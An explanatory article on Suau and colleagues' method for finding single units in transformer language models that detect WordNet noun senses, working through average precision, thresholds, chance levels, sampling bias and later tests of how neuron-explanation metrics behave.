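# Finding units in language models that detect concepts, and counting the concepts they cover

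## Units, concepts and labelled sentences

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, given the text before or around them. To do this, it computes intermediate numbers, more than 400,000 for each word in a model such as GPT-2 large. Each place in the network that produces one of these numbers is called a unit, or neuron. A simple way to find out what a unit responds to is to treat it as a yes-or-no detector for a concept, by feeding the model sentences with and without the concept and checking whether the unit's value separates them.

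In 2020, Xavier Suau, Luca Zappella and Nicholas Apostoloff at Apple tested every unit of ten models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, as a detector for each of 1,641 concepts. They scored each unit by average precision, which reaches 1 when every sentence with the concept ranks above every sentence without it. For each model, they reported the share of concepts whose best unit passed a threshold. The meaning of that share depends a good deal on what counts as a unit and as a concept.

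The idea of counting detectors came from work on images. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues studied networks that classify pictures, comparing the regions where a unit was active with regions that people had labelled, such as a lamp or a dog. A unit counted as a detector for a label if the two sets of regions overlapped well enough, and the number of different concepts with a detector became a way to compare networks. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021), the follow-up to their 2020 study, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff name this line of work as their inspiration. They had to change the test because each of their sentences is labelled only as containing the concept or not, with no outlined region to overlap with.

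Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever described a forerunner in text, the "sentiment neuron", in 2017. They trained a classifier to tell favourable from unfavourable text using the internal numbers of an LSTM, an older type of model that processes text one step at a time. They penalised the sum of the classifier's absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which pushes most weights to zero, so the classifier relied on few units, and one of these tracked sentiment. The 2020 procedure scores each unit directly, without a classifier, so adding a concept requires only a new set of labelled sentences.

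### The transformer block and its units

The ten models are all transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. The length of this vector, called the embedding width $D$, is 1,280 in GPT-2 large and 1,024 in RoBERTa large. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks with the same layout but different weights. In each block, an attention module moves information between token positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately.

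Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe both parts as adding their results to a running vector, the residual stream. If one leaves out the normalisation steps, a block turns its input $h$ into

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h' + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Four linear layers do most of the work, "linear" meaning that every output is a weighted sum of the inputs, usually plus a constant. The 2020 study labels them as follows.

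| Label | What the layer computes | Outputs per token | In GPT-2 large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | queries, keys and values for attention | $3D$ | 3,840 |
| Aproj | the attention module's contribution to the residual stream | $D$ | 1,280 |
| B | the wide middle of the MLP ($W_1$) | $4D$ | 5,120 |
| Bproj | the MLP's contribution to the residual stream ($W_2$) | $D$ | 1,280 |

Layer A produces a query, a key and a value vector at each position. The more closely one position's query matches another's key, the more of the other position's value it receives. Aproj mixes the values received. Layer B then expands the result to four times the embedding width, and Bproj reduces it back to the embedding width.

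A unit is one output of one of these layers, for example output 17 of layer B in block 20. It produces a new value at each token. Each block has $3D + D + 4D + D = 9D$ units. GPT-2 large has 36 blocks, which gives 36 × 9 × 1,280 = 414,720 units, and RoBERTa large has 24 blocks, which gives 24 × 9 × 1,024 = 221,184.

Many later papers use "neuron" more narrowly. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses the word only for units in the middle of the MLP, which here means layer B alone. By this definition GPT-2 large has 184,320 neurons, four ninths of the count above. The difference matters when comparing figures across papers. For GPT-2 XL, the next model up, Feldhus and Kopf give a total of 307,200 neurons, counting only the MLP middle. The 2020 study's rule would give 691,200, since the model has 48 blocks of width 1,600.

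There is also an architectural reason to expect more from layer B than from the other layers. As Barez and colleagues explain, the nonlinear function in the MLP acts on each coordinate separately, which gives individual coordinates their own role in the computation. The coordinates of the residual stream have no comparable role. If one rotated the stream's whole coordinate system and adjusted the neighbouring weights to match, the model would compute essentially the same thing. Aproj and Bproj write straight into that stream, so a concept could well lie there along a direction that combines many units and matches no single one. This argument does not settle where the best units are, and Suau and colleagues searched all four layers.

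The models also differ in how much of the sentence a unit's value can depend on. BERT and RoBERTa learned to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. GPT-2 predicts each token from the earlier ones only, so the probability of a sentence is the product $p(x) = \prod_t p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, and its attention modules give later positions no weight. Take the sentence "The chair stood vacant until the university appointed a new professor." In RoBERTa, a unit's value at "chair" can depend on "professor". In GPT-2, only values further along the sentence can reflect that this chair is a post and not a piece of furniture. GPT-2's units can still separate the two meanings, because the scoring uses every position in the sentence.

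### From dictionary senses to labelled sentences

Suau and colleagues define a concept as a set of example sentences, each labelled 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. A concept can be as broad as sport or as narrow as one football team, provided someone can collect the sentences. The concept is then whatever separates the positive sentences from the negative ones, including differences that nobody intended.

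The labels come from WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton University that divides words into senses and gives each sense a key. In the key `chair%1:06:00`, `chair` is the dictionary form of the word, 1 marks a noun, 06 is WordNet's category for man-made objects, and 00 distinguishes this sense from other senses of the same word in that category.

| Sense key | WordNet's definition |
| --- | --- |
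| `chair%1:06:00` | a seat for one person, with a support for the back |
| `chair%1:04:00` | the position of professor |
| `lead%1:27:00` | a soft heavy toxic malleable metallic element |
| `lead%1:07:02` | an advantage held by a competitor in a race |

Every key in the 2020 concept list has a 1 after the percent sign, which marks a noun. The count therefore covers only nouns, and how well a model handles verbs, negation or tone of voice does not affect it.

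The sentences come from OneSec, a corpus that a program labelled. In *Just “OneSeC” for Producing Multilingual Sense-Annotated Data*, Scarlini, Pasini and Navigli (2019) assume that a word keeps a single sense within one Wikipedia category. If "lead" means the metal in a category about chemical elements, then every "lead" in that category's articles is labelled with that sense. The method yields hundreds of thousands of sentences, each with one word marked and labelled with its sense, without anyone having to read them. Scarlini and colleagues trained a program on this data to tell word senses apart, and it did better than the same kind of program trained on other automatically or semi-automatically labelled data. This shows that the labels are good enough to learn from, but not that every label is right, and Suau and colleagues list inconsistencies in OneSec among the limitations of their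 work.

They built two kinds of concept from this corpus, keeping only senses with more than 100 sentences:

- A *sense concept* sets sentences with the keyword in one sense against sentences chosen at random from those tagged for other words. For `chair%1:06:00`, the positives are sentences about seats, and the negatives are about elevators, juries, oil and so on. There are 1,344 of these.
- A *homograph concept* sets one sense of the keyword against another sense of the same keyword. For "chair", the positives are about professorships and the negatives about seats; for "lead", the positives are about the metal and the negatives about races. There are 297 of these.

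Each concept has 100 to 1,000 positive sentences and 100 to 1,000 negative ones. The average is about 1,500 sentences per concept, or roughly 2.5 million for the whole set. In the follow-up, Suau and colleagues say they use more negatives than positives because sentences without a concept vary far more than sentences with it.

What a high score can mean depends on the choice of negative sentences. For the sense concept, the word "chair" occurs in every positive sentence and almost no negative ones, so a unit that only detects the word would score very well. (Sentences are selected by their marked word, so one tagged for "table" could also contain "chair", but this must be rare.) For the homograph concept, the keyword occurs in both positive and negative sentences, so detecting it is not enough for a high score.

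OneSec assigns senses by Wikipedia category, so sentences about lead the metal tend to come from articles on chemistry or mining, and sentences about a lead in a race from articles on sport. A unit that responds to chemistry in general could separate them without reflecting anything specific to the word "lead". Whether this is a failure is partly a matter of taste, since people also rely heavily on topic to tell the senses apart. But even a perfect score on a homograph concept does not prove that a unit encodes a word's meaning.

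"Homograph" is also a loose term here. The two leads are unrelated words with the same spelling and different pronunciations, while the two chairs are related meanings of one word. Other pairs are much closer in meaning. One concept contrasts "market" as the customers for a product with "market" as the world of commercial activity, a distinction many human readers would struggle to make. At the other extreme, the list contrasts London the city with London the novelist. A homograph concept can be hard for a model because the model is poor or because the distinction is slight, and a single threshold for all 297 cannot separate these two causes.

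Suau and colleagues chose OneSec for the follow-up partly because its text comes from Wikipedia, which was not in GPT-2's training data. But the training data for BERT and RoBERTa included English Wikipedia, so those models may have been trained on many of the test sentences, though without the sense labels.

### Units that respond to more than one thing

A unit that ranks nearly all the seat sentences above nearly all the others may respond to more than chairs. Many units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no evident connection. (The term here describes units, not words with several senses, such as "chair".) Feldhus and Kopf regard polysemanticity as a basic challenge to the neuron as a unit of interpretation, since no single coherent description fits a polysemantic unit well.

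The test described above can easily miss that a unit responds to more than one concept. Suppose a unit activates equally strongly for seats and for volcanic eruptions, another listed concept. The negatives for `chair%1:06:00` are at most 1,000 sentences, spread at random over more than a thousand other senses, so each of those senses supplies less than one sentence on average. With at most one eruption sentence among the negatives, the unit's score for chairs would hardly drop. The same unit could score as the best in the model for both chairs and eruptions.

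Outside the test set, in a newspaper that covers volcanoes more often than furniture, most of this unit's high values would have nothing to do with chairs. The score supports only the claim that the unit's value is higher when the concept is present than on a random sample of other sentences. "This unit detects X" also suggests that a high value means X is present. Supporting that claim would require negatives that contain the unit's other triggers, and nobody knows in advance what those are.

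Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two concepts and changing its value alters the model's behaviour with respect to both. Ranking sentences cannot show that changing the unit's value has this effect, even for one concept.

Researchers don't yet know why models have polysemantic units. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model encodes more features than its vectors have dimensions, so features have to share coordinates. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic units arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

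Sharing can also cause the search to miss concepts that the model encodes. If a model encodes "the position of professor" as a pattern across fifty units, each of which also takes part in other patterns, every unit may score poorly on its own, and the concept then counts as missing.

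## Scoring every unit and choosing the best one

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, scored every unit on its own, which is why a concept spread over fifty units can escape the search. Trying out groups of units by brute force would be hopeless. In the follow-up, Suau and colleagues put the number of ways to pick 30 units from GPT-2 large at 1.28 × 10¹³⁶. Single units are few enough to try them all. For each concept, the search runs as follows:

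1. Run every positive and negative sentence through the model and record each unit's value at each token.
2. For each unit, keep only its highest value in each sentence.
3. For each unit, sort the sentences by this value, highest first, and compute the average precision (AP) of the resulting order.
4. Take the highest AP that any unit reaches. This is the concept's best-unit score.
5. Count the concept as acquired if its best-unit score is at least $\gamma$, the acquisition threshold.

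None of the steps involves training. The model's weights stay as they are, and the labels come in only at step 3.

### One value per sentence

A unit produces one value per token, but each sentence has only one label. Step 2, known as max-pooling, deals with this mismatch. If $z^m_{i,t}$ is the value of unit $m$ at token $t$ of sentence $i$, the unit's response to the whole sentence is

$$u^m_i = \max_t z^m_{i,t}.$$

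The maximum leaves out padding, the filler tokens that bring sentences to a common length so that the model can process them together.

Max-pooling discards the position of the highest value, so a unit that peaks at "chair" and one that peaks at "university" can give the same response to a sentence about a vacant professorship. The score alone doesn't show whether a unit responds to the keyword, to a word that often accompanies it, or to the general subject. Max-pooling also discards the number of peaks, so a sentence that mentions chairs five times won't necessarily rank above one that mentions them once.

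Longer sentences also tend to have higher maximums. Suppose a unit's values were pure noise, independent from token to token. A sentence of 30 tokens would then have a higher maximum than a sentence of 20 tokens 60% of the time, because it holds 30 of the 50 values. Real units are not pure noise, but if a concept's positive sentences are longer than its negative ones, many units will score a little above chance for that reason alone.

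A more serious gap is that this method misses units whose activation drops when a concept appears. Suppose a unit's activation is around 2 on ordinary text and drops to −3 at the word "chair". The other tokens in the sentence still reach 2, so the maximum barely changes and the unit doesn't appear to detect the concept. If the unit stayed low throughout every sentence about chairs, it would rank all the positives last and get a very poor score, even though it separates the two sets perfectly. Later layers can use a drop as easily as a rise by giving it a negative weight. A second search with all the signs reversed would find such units, and recording each unit's minimum along with its maximum would avoid a second run of the model.

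Looking only for high values makes the most sense in layer B, the wide middle of the MLP, because the nonlinear function that follows it passes on large positive values and shrinks most of the negative ones toward zero. For Aproj and Bproj, which write to the residual stream, the choice of sign is arbitrary.

### Average precision

Once every sentence has a response, the unit puts them in order. *Precision* at a given rank is the share of positives among the sentences down to that rank, and *recall* is the share of all positives found so far. AP is the area under the curve that plots one against the other. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, gives an equivalent form that is easier to work with by hand. If there are $R$ positives and the $i$-th of them stands at rank $n_i$, then

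$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{n_i}.$$

In words, stop at each positive sentence, note the precision there, and average these values.

If a unit ranks three positive and three negative sentences in the order + + − + − −, the precision is 1/1 at the first positive, 2/2 at the second, and 3/4 at the third, which is at rank 4. The AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.917. Another common score, the area under the ROC curve, is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive ranks higher. In this example, it is 8/9, or 0.889.

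The two scores treat the position of a mistake differently, as one can see by moving the misplaced negative further up.

| Order, highest response first | AP | Area under the ROC curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| + + − + − − | 0.917 | 0.889 |
| + − + + − − | 0.806 | 0.778 |
| − + + + − − | 0.639 | 0.667 |

Each move lowers the ROC area by 0.111. The first move lowers AP by 0.111 and the second lowers it by 0.167, because a negative near the top lowers the precision at every positive below it.

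The middle row comes from a conference talk by Suau and colleagues, whose slides show a unit responding to three positive sentences with 0.83, 1.74 and 0.98, and to three negative ones with 0.12, 0.06 and 1.01. The slide lists the unit's AP as 0.87, but these six values give 0.806. The sentence lists on the slide end in ellipses, so the printed figure may have been calculated from a longer list, or it may be a placeholder.

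AP depends only on how a unit's responses rank from highest to lowest. Multiplying them all by ten would not change the score, so AP can compare units that work on very different scales. But AP does not supply a cut-off, so anyone who wants to use a unit as a yes-or-no detector still has to decide how high a value means yes.

### The best unit and the threshold

Write $\mathrm{AP}^m_c$ for the AP of unit $m$ on concept $c$. The best-unit score is the maximum over all $M$ units in the model,

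$$\mathrm{AP}^\star_c = \max_{1 \le m \le M} \mathrm{AP}^m_c,$$

and concept expertise is the share of the concept set $C$ for which this maximum reaches the threshold:

$$\mathcal{X}_\gamma = \frac{\left|\{c \in C : \mathrm{AP}^\star_c \ge \gamma\}\right|}{|C|}.$$

Suau and colleagues set $\gamma$ at 0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homograph concepts, the values at which the count tracked benchmark results most closely. They use 0.95 for some of their charts.

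Both steps discard information. A concept with one excellent unit counts the same as a concept with fifty, and a concept whose best unit falls just below the threshold counts the same as one whose best unit falls far below it. In GPT-2 large, the best unit for `chair%1:06:00`, the piece of furniture, scores 0.9935, so the model has acquired the concept at a threshold of 0.95 or 0.99 but not at 0.997.

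### Computing cost

Running the sentences through the model takes the most time. Suau and colleagues estimate this time from a published benchmark in which BERT base processes a 128-token sentence in 9 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU). At that rate, about 2.5 million sentences would take 6.15 hours on one GPU, or roughly 45 minutes on eight, since the concepts can be divided among them. Storing one AP for each pair of unit and concept takes about 2.5 gigabytes for GPT-2 large.

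In the follow-up, Suau and colleagues report how long it takes to add one concept, using 1,500 sentences and a GPT-2 model. Computing the responses takes 24 seconds on a GPU, and computing the AP of every unit takes another 13 seconds on a CPU. Without a GPU, the total is 113 seconds. At 37 seconds each, all 1,641 concepts would take about 17 hours, with over a third of that time spent on sorting and scoring.

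Running each distinct sentence through the model only once would save much of the work. A sentence about chairs may be a positive example for two concepts and a negative one for several others, and the units respond to it the same way each time. But storing the units' maxima for one sentence in GPT-2 large takes about 1.7 megabytes, so a million sentences would need about 1.7 terabytes.

Suau and colleagues offer the count as an alternative to benchmarks that requires less computation. They report that a single evaluation of BERT base on SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, takes 24 minutes. But they argue that a full comparison needs many such runs, because it covers many tasks and each one requires repeated training to find good settings.

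### How few mistakes the high thresholds allow

A threshold of 0.997 sounds like a demand for 99.7% accuracy, but AP does not work that way. Suppose a unit ranks all $R$ positives above all the negatives, except for one negative that comes first. The $i$-th positive then stands at rank $i + 1$, and

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{i+1} = 1 - \frac{H_{R+1} - 1}{R}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n.$$

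With 100 positives this gives 0.958, and with 1,000 positives 0.994. The score would reach 0.997 only with nearly 2,500 positives, and Suau and colleagues never used more than 1,000. None of their sense concepts could therefore pass with a negative sentence in first place, however good the rest of the ranking. (The 0.9935 for the chair happens to be what a unit gets for exactly this one mistake with 1,000 positives. Many other rankings produce the same figure.)

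The negative lowers the score less if it ranks further down. To keep the score at 0.997 or above, it must rank below at least 74 of the positives when there are 100, and below at least 49 when there are 1,000. The homograph threshold of 0.985 allows more errors. With 100 positives, the negative must rank below at least 22 of them, and with 1,000, a unit still passes with two negatives at the very top.

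This kind of mistake can come from a wrong label rather than from the unit. Suppose a sentence about chairs is labeled as a negative. A perfect chair detector correctly gives it a high value, so it ranks somewhere among the positives. If every position there is equally likely, this one wrong label keeps the perfect unit's score below 0.997 about three times in four when there are 100 positives, but only about one time in twenty when there are 1,000. With 1,000 positives, it takes about three wrong labels to bring the perfect unit's expected score down to the threshold.

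Errors in the other direction lower the score less. If a sentence without the concept is labeled positive and the unit ranks it last, the AP is 0.995 with 100 sentences of each kind and 0.9995 with 1,000 of each. In the larger set, it would take about half a dozen such sentences to push the score below 0.997. So a concept with few sentences can fail because of one wrong label of either kind, while a concept with many has more room for error.

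Negative sentences that happen to contain the keyword act like wrongly labeled examples for a unit that detects it. They are rare for "chair", but a word such as "time" or "year" appears in sentences on any subject, so a sample of 1,000 negatives must contain it quite a few times.

The published scores for GPT-2 large fit this explanation fairly well. One sense of "time" scores lowest of the 1,344 sense concepts, at 0.744. "Year", "use", "work", "man" and "state" each have a sense among the lowest twelve. But so do "ringer", "canon" and "outpost", which are too rare for stray occurrences to matter, so there must be other causes.

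The number of positives may also explain why two senses of the same common word can score so differently. Another sense of "time" reaches 0.929. Suppose the word appears in 50 of the 1,000 negatives for each sense, and the best unit only detects the word, so it cannot separate those 50 from the positives. Its AP would be about 0.68 with 100 positives and about 0.95 with 1,000. Suau and colleagues conclude that a concept's meaning matters from a similar gap between two senses of "one" (0.989 for the number, 0.878 for a single person or thing). Meaning may well matter, but sample sizes alone could also produce a gap of this size.

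### What chance produces

If a unit ranks the sentences at random, positives are equally likely at every rank, so its precision, and therefore its AP, stays close to the share of positives in the set. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* gives this chance level as $P/(P+N)$ for $P$ positives and $N$ negatives, which is 0.5 for a balanced set and 0.09 when there are ten negatives per positive. The ROC area of a random ranking is 0.5 whatever the share of positives.

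As Bestgen shows, the share of positives is slightly too low as an estimate of chance. With two positives among five items, the average AP over all ten possible orders is 0.593, not 0.4. The gap shrinks quickly and stays below 0.01 from about 600 items on. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive a closed formula, which for a full ranking of $n$ sentences with $R$ positives becomes

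$$E[\mathrm{AP}] = \frac{R-1}{n-1} + \frac{n-R}{n(n-1)}\,H_n.$$

For 100 positives and 100 negatives this is 0.512.

The 2020 rules allow 100 to 1,000 positive sentences and 100 to 1,000 negative ones, so the share of positives could in principle range from 9% to 91%. The table shows how this share affects AP. The last column gives the precision at each share for a single detector that fires on 90% of positive sentences and 5% of negative ones.

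| Positives | Negatives | AP of a random ranking | Precision of the same detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. A concept with many positives and few negatives therefore reaches a fixed threshold more easily, for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

The ratio of positive to negative sentences certainly varied. The lowest homograph score in GPT-2 large is 0.294, for "surprise" as an event against "surprise" as a feeling. With 100 sentences on each side, even a unit that ranked every positive below every negative would score 0.309. Among 414,720 units, at least one will match the chance level, which equals the share of positives, so that share can hardly have been above 29%. That means at least 2.4 negatives for every positive.

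The published list of scores does not include the number of sentences used for each one, so middling scores are hard to interpret. For example, the two senses of "market" score 0.524 in GPT-2 large. That is no better than chance if the sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives, but if there were ten negatives per positive, it is far above chance and the model has a unit that partly separates the two senses.

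One way around this is to convert every area under a precision-recall curve to the value it would have if 10% of the samples were positive. *CoCoScore*, a study of text mining, does this to compare results across datasets. Another is to measure how many standard deviations a score lies above chance, using the spread of random scores. Manzhos and colleagues provide the variance needed for this, and *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* also derives it, to attach a p-value to the curve.

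The spread also helps to answer an obvious objection to the whole search. With 414,720 candidates, surely some unit will look good by accident. Suppose every unit ranked 100 positives and 100 negatives at random, independently of the others. The ROC area of one such unit has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{100 + 100 + 1}{12 \times 100 \times 100}} \approx 0.041.$$

The highest of 414,720 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the best unit would reach an ROC area of about 0.69 by chance, or an AP of roughly 0.7. With 1,000 sentences on each side, the best ROC area expected by chance falls to about 0.56.

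Luck of this kind cannot produce an AP of 0.95 on a balanced set. The formulas of Manzhos and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 0.035 for the AP of a random ranking of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, so 0.95 is more than twelve standard deviations above the mean. Luck does matter a great deal at low thresholds. Suau and colleagues considered thresholds $\gamma$ from 0.5 upwards, and at 0.6 a model made of random units would "acquire" practically every concept with 100 positive and 100 negative sentences.

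Real units are not independent, since many of them respond to related things. This leaves fewer separate attempts, so the estimate is, if anything, too high. The number of units also makes little difference. BERT base has 82,944 units by the same counting rule, a fifth of GPT-2 large's total, and its best random unit would reach 0.68 instead of 0.69. If larger models get more concepts past a high threshold, the reason is not that more units give them more chances of a high score by luck.

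A random ranking is easy to beat, though. Beating it by twelve standard deviations rules out luck, but the result could still come from an unintended difference between the two sets of sentences, such as their style or length.

### Choosing and scoring on the same sentences

Suau and colleagues report no held-out sentences. They split the benchmark tasks 60 to 40, but only to check how stable their thresholds are. They use the same sentences to pick the best unit and to score it. This biases the score upwards, because the unit with the highest AP ranks first partly because this particular sample happened to favour it.

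The usual remedy is to choose the unit using some of the sentences and score it on the rest. The best of the random units above, which scored 0.69, would fall to about 0.5 on the new sentences. A unit that really detects the word "chair" would lose very little, because new sentences about chairs will also contain the word.

Near the high thresholds, however, a small sampling error can be enough to lift a unit over the threshold. For a unit whose true ROC area is 0.990, a standard approximation puts the standard error at about 0.007 with 100 sentences of each kind, and at about 0.002 with 1,000. AP should behave similarly on a balanced set. So with 100 sentences of each kind, an overestimate of one standard error would take a unit from 0.990 to 0.997. A concept may have several such units, and the search keeps the one with the highest measured score. Using a held-out set would probably lower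 the number of acquired concepts, mostly among those with few sentences. It should change the order of the models much less, since the bias raises the counts for all ten.

Holding out sentences makes the AP more sensitive to single errors for small concepts. If half of a concept's 100 positives are held out, one negative ranked above those 50 lowers an otherwise perfect AP to 0.930. Cross-validation reduces this problem by rotating the parts, so that each sentence is used once for scoring and the rest of the time for picking the unit.

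The split should also keep all sentences from the same Wikipedia article in the same half. Two sentences from an article on lead mining share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so if they were in different halves, a unit that responds to that article would score well on both. Even with a proper split, the corpus still has labelling errors, and a word's sense is still linked to the topic of the text, so a unit for chemistry would still score well as a detector of "lead" the metal.

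## Tests of the score on units whose concept is known

A unit can have a high AP for one concept but actually detect another, such as chemistry instead of "lead" the metal. It is hard to find out how often this happens for units in the middle of a network, because nobody knows for certain which concepts they detect.

Earlier comparisons of search methods did not have units whose concept was known. They commonly ranked units by their relevance to some property of the text, trained a classifier on only the top units, and used its accuracy to measure the quality of the ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) objects that this confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier, since a strong classifier can do well with mediocre units. It proposes testing every ranking with two classifiers, at least one of which was not used to produce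 the ranking. Each classifier uses only the top $k$ units, for increasing values of $k$.

The 2020 search ranks units without a classifier, so it avoids this confusion. A test with growing $k$ could still provide information that AP doesn't. If the top fifty units for "chair" all respond to the word in the same way, each has a high AP, but a classifier using all fifty will hardly do better than one using a single unit.

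*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) uses ideas from voting theory to make up for the lack of a standard metric and benchmark. Its two metrics score a method higher the more its chosen units agree with those chosen by other methods. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because methods with the same fault also agree.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) took units with a known or well-matched concept and deliberately corrupted the labels, so that they had known correct answers to test against. They study how well a short description of a unit, called an explanation, fits it. Previous studies had measured this in many ways, from asking crowdworkers about the inputs with the highest activations to having a language model predict the activations. Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly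 all of these methods compare two lists, the unit's activation on each input and the concept's presence in each input. They could therefore test 18 metrics on the same data.

Their example is a unit that is active only on pets. The data are six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three.

| Description | Share of active pictures that fit it (their "recall") | Share of fitting pictures that are active (their "precision") | Intersection over union |
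| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall although it is too broad, and "dog" gets perfect precision although it is too narrow. Only intersection over union, the number of pictures that both activate the unit and fit the concept divided by the number that do at least one of these, singles out "pet".

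Oikarinen and colleagues reverse the usual roles of precision and recall. When a unit serves as a detector, the concept label is the ground truth and the activation is the prediction. They treat the activation as the ground truth and the description as the prediction, so their recall is the detector's precision and vice versa.

Two tests generalize the example. The *missing-labels test* deletes a random half of the correct concept labels, which is like describing the pets unit as a dog unit. The *extra-labels test* labels random inputs as positive, roughly doubling the number of positive labels, which is like describing it as an animal unit. Either change should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues measure the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a metric passes if this share is above 90% in every test.

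Both tests used real units in eight settings, six with image models and two with the output units of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. They also used simulated perfect units, which are active exactly when the concept is present, for concepts present in as many as half of all inputs or as few as one in 10,000.

The swap also affects the names of the curves. Their "AUPRC" ranks inputs by the concept label and takes the active inputs as the truth. They use "Inverse AUPRC" for AP as Suau and colleagues use it, which ranks the sentences by the unit's activation. The table gives both directions, with the results for real units. The last column comes from a separate experiment on matching units to concepts, described below.

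| Metric | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Matching units to concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP, as in the 2020 search ("Inverse AUPRC") | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.690 |
| AP with the roles swapped ("AUPRC") | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| ROC area, as in the previous section ("Inverse AUC") | 52.8% | over 99.9% | 0.757 |
| ROC area with the roles swapped ("AUC") | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
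| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |

AP passes on real units in both directions, while the ROC area fails one test in each. The reason for the failures is that most concepts are rare. Suppose a perfect unit is active on a share $\gamma$ of the inputs, and the test deletes half of the labels. Half of the active inputs now count as negatives, but they are few among all the other negatives, and the ROC area falls only by

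$$\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}.$$

When half of a concept's labels are missing, the ROC area of a perfect detector falls by about 0.00025 if the concept is in one input out of a thousand. AP falls from 1 to 0.5 however rare the concept is, because half of the inputs at the top of the ranking now count as wrong. In GPT-2 small, missing labels lowered AP for 98% of output units and the ROC area for only 34%.

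The AP of the 2020 search does fail one simulated test, the one with extra labels on a concept found in about half of all inputs. After the labels double, the perfect unit ranks half of the positives first and cannot tell the other half from the negatives. If one treats the tied inputs as a single step of the curve, the result is

$$\mathrm{AP} = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2\gamma = \tfrac12 + \gamma.$$

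At $\gamma = 0.1$ the score drops to 0.6. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the doubled labels cover every input, so any ranking scores 1. Oikarinen and colleagues call the metric borderline for this reason and advise caution with very common concepts.

Because randomly spoiled labels may seem artificial, another test used real categories from WordNet on an image model. It replaced either a class with the next broader one or a broad category with its largest subclass. In both cases, the AP of the 2020 search fell for more than 99% of units.

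### Matching units to concepts

The last column comes from an experiment in which Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose function is known from the model's design. For example, each output unit of an image classifier stands for one class, and each output unit of GPT-2 stands for one possible next token. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. Each number in the column is itself an AP, computed over pairings, where 1 means the scores separate correct from incorrect pairings perfectly and about 0 is what guessing would give.

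AP, computed as in the 2020 search, averages 0.690 over ten settings, well below correlation's 0.877, and its results vary widely. With ImageNet's 1,000 picture classes and correct labels, it scores 0.9999, the best of all the metrics. It scores 0.931 on GPT-2 small and 0.978 on GPT-2 XL. When 400 units for broader categories are added to the ImageNet classes, it drops to 0.113, and in two settings with attributes of birds, such as wing colour, it scores 0.398 and 0.130.

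A likely cause is that the chance level of AP rises with the share of positives, so a wrong pairing with a common concept can score higher than a right one with a rare concept. The 1,000 ImageNet classes are all equally rare, which removes the problem. The detector's precision has the same weakness and falls sharply in the same three settings, to 0.083, 0.396 and 0.108. Correlation subtracts the average from both lists, so an unrelated pairing scores about zero however common the concept is. Concept frequency may not be the full explanation, since AP recovers to 0.669 on the larger ImageNet set when a model supplies the concept labels.

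Cosine similarity did almost as well as correlation, but it is unsuitable for many uses because it changes when a constant is added to every activation, a shift the next layer could easily cancel. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one of the bird settings, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.899 to 0.044, while the results for AP and correlation did not change.

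### From explaining a unit to searching for one

The 2020 search instead fixes a concept and compares units. All the units rank the same sentences, so the chance level is the same for each and cannot give a wrong unit an advantage. The 0.690 figure therefore does not estimate how often the search picks a wrong unit.

The two label tests carry over more directly. Deleting half of a unit's labels has the same effect as searching for a concept and finding a unit that is active twice as often as it should be. The scores below are for 100 positive and 1,000 negative sentences and units that are either on or off, again with ties treated as a single step.

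| The unit is on for | AP | ROC area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all 100 positives, no negatives | 1 | 1 |
| all 100 positives and 100 negatives | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 50 positives, no negatives | 0.55 | 0.75 |

A threshold of 0.95 on the ROC area would accept the unit in the middle row, even though half the sentences that activate it lack the concept. On AP, both faulty units score far below the thresholds that Suau and colleagues used. This is a good argument for their choice of AP.

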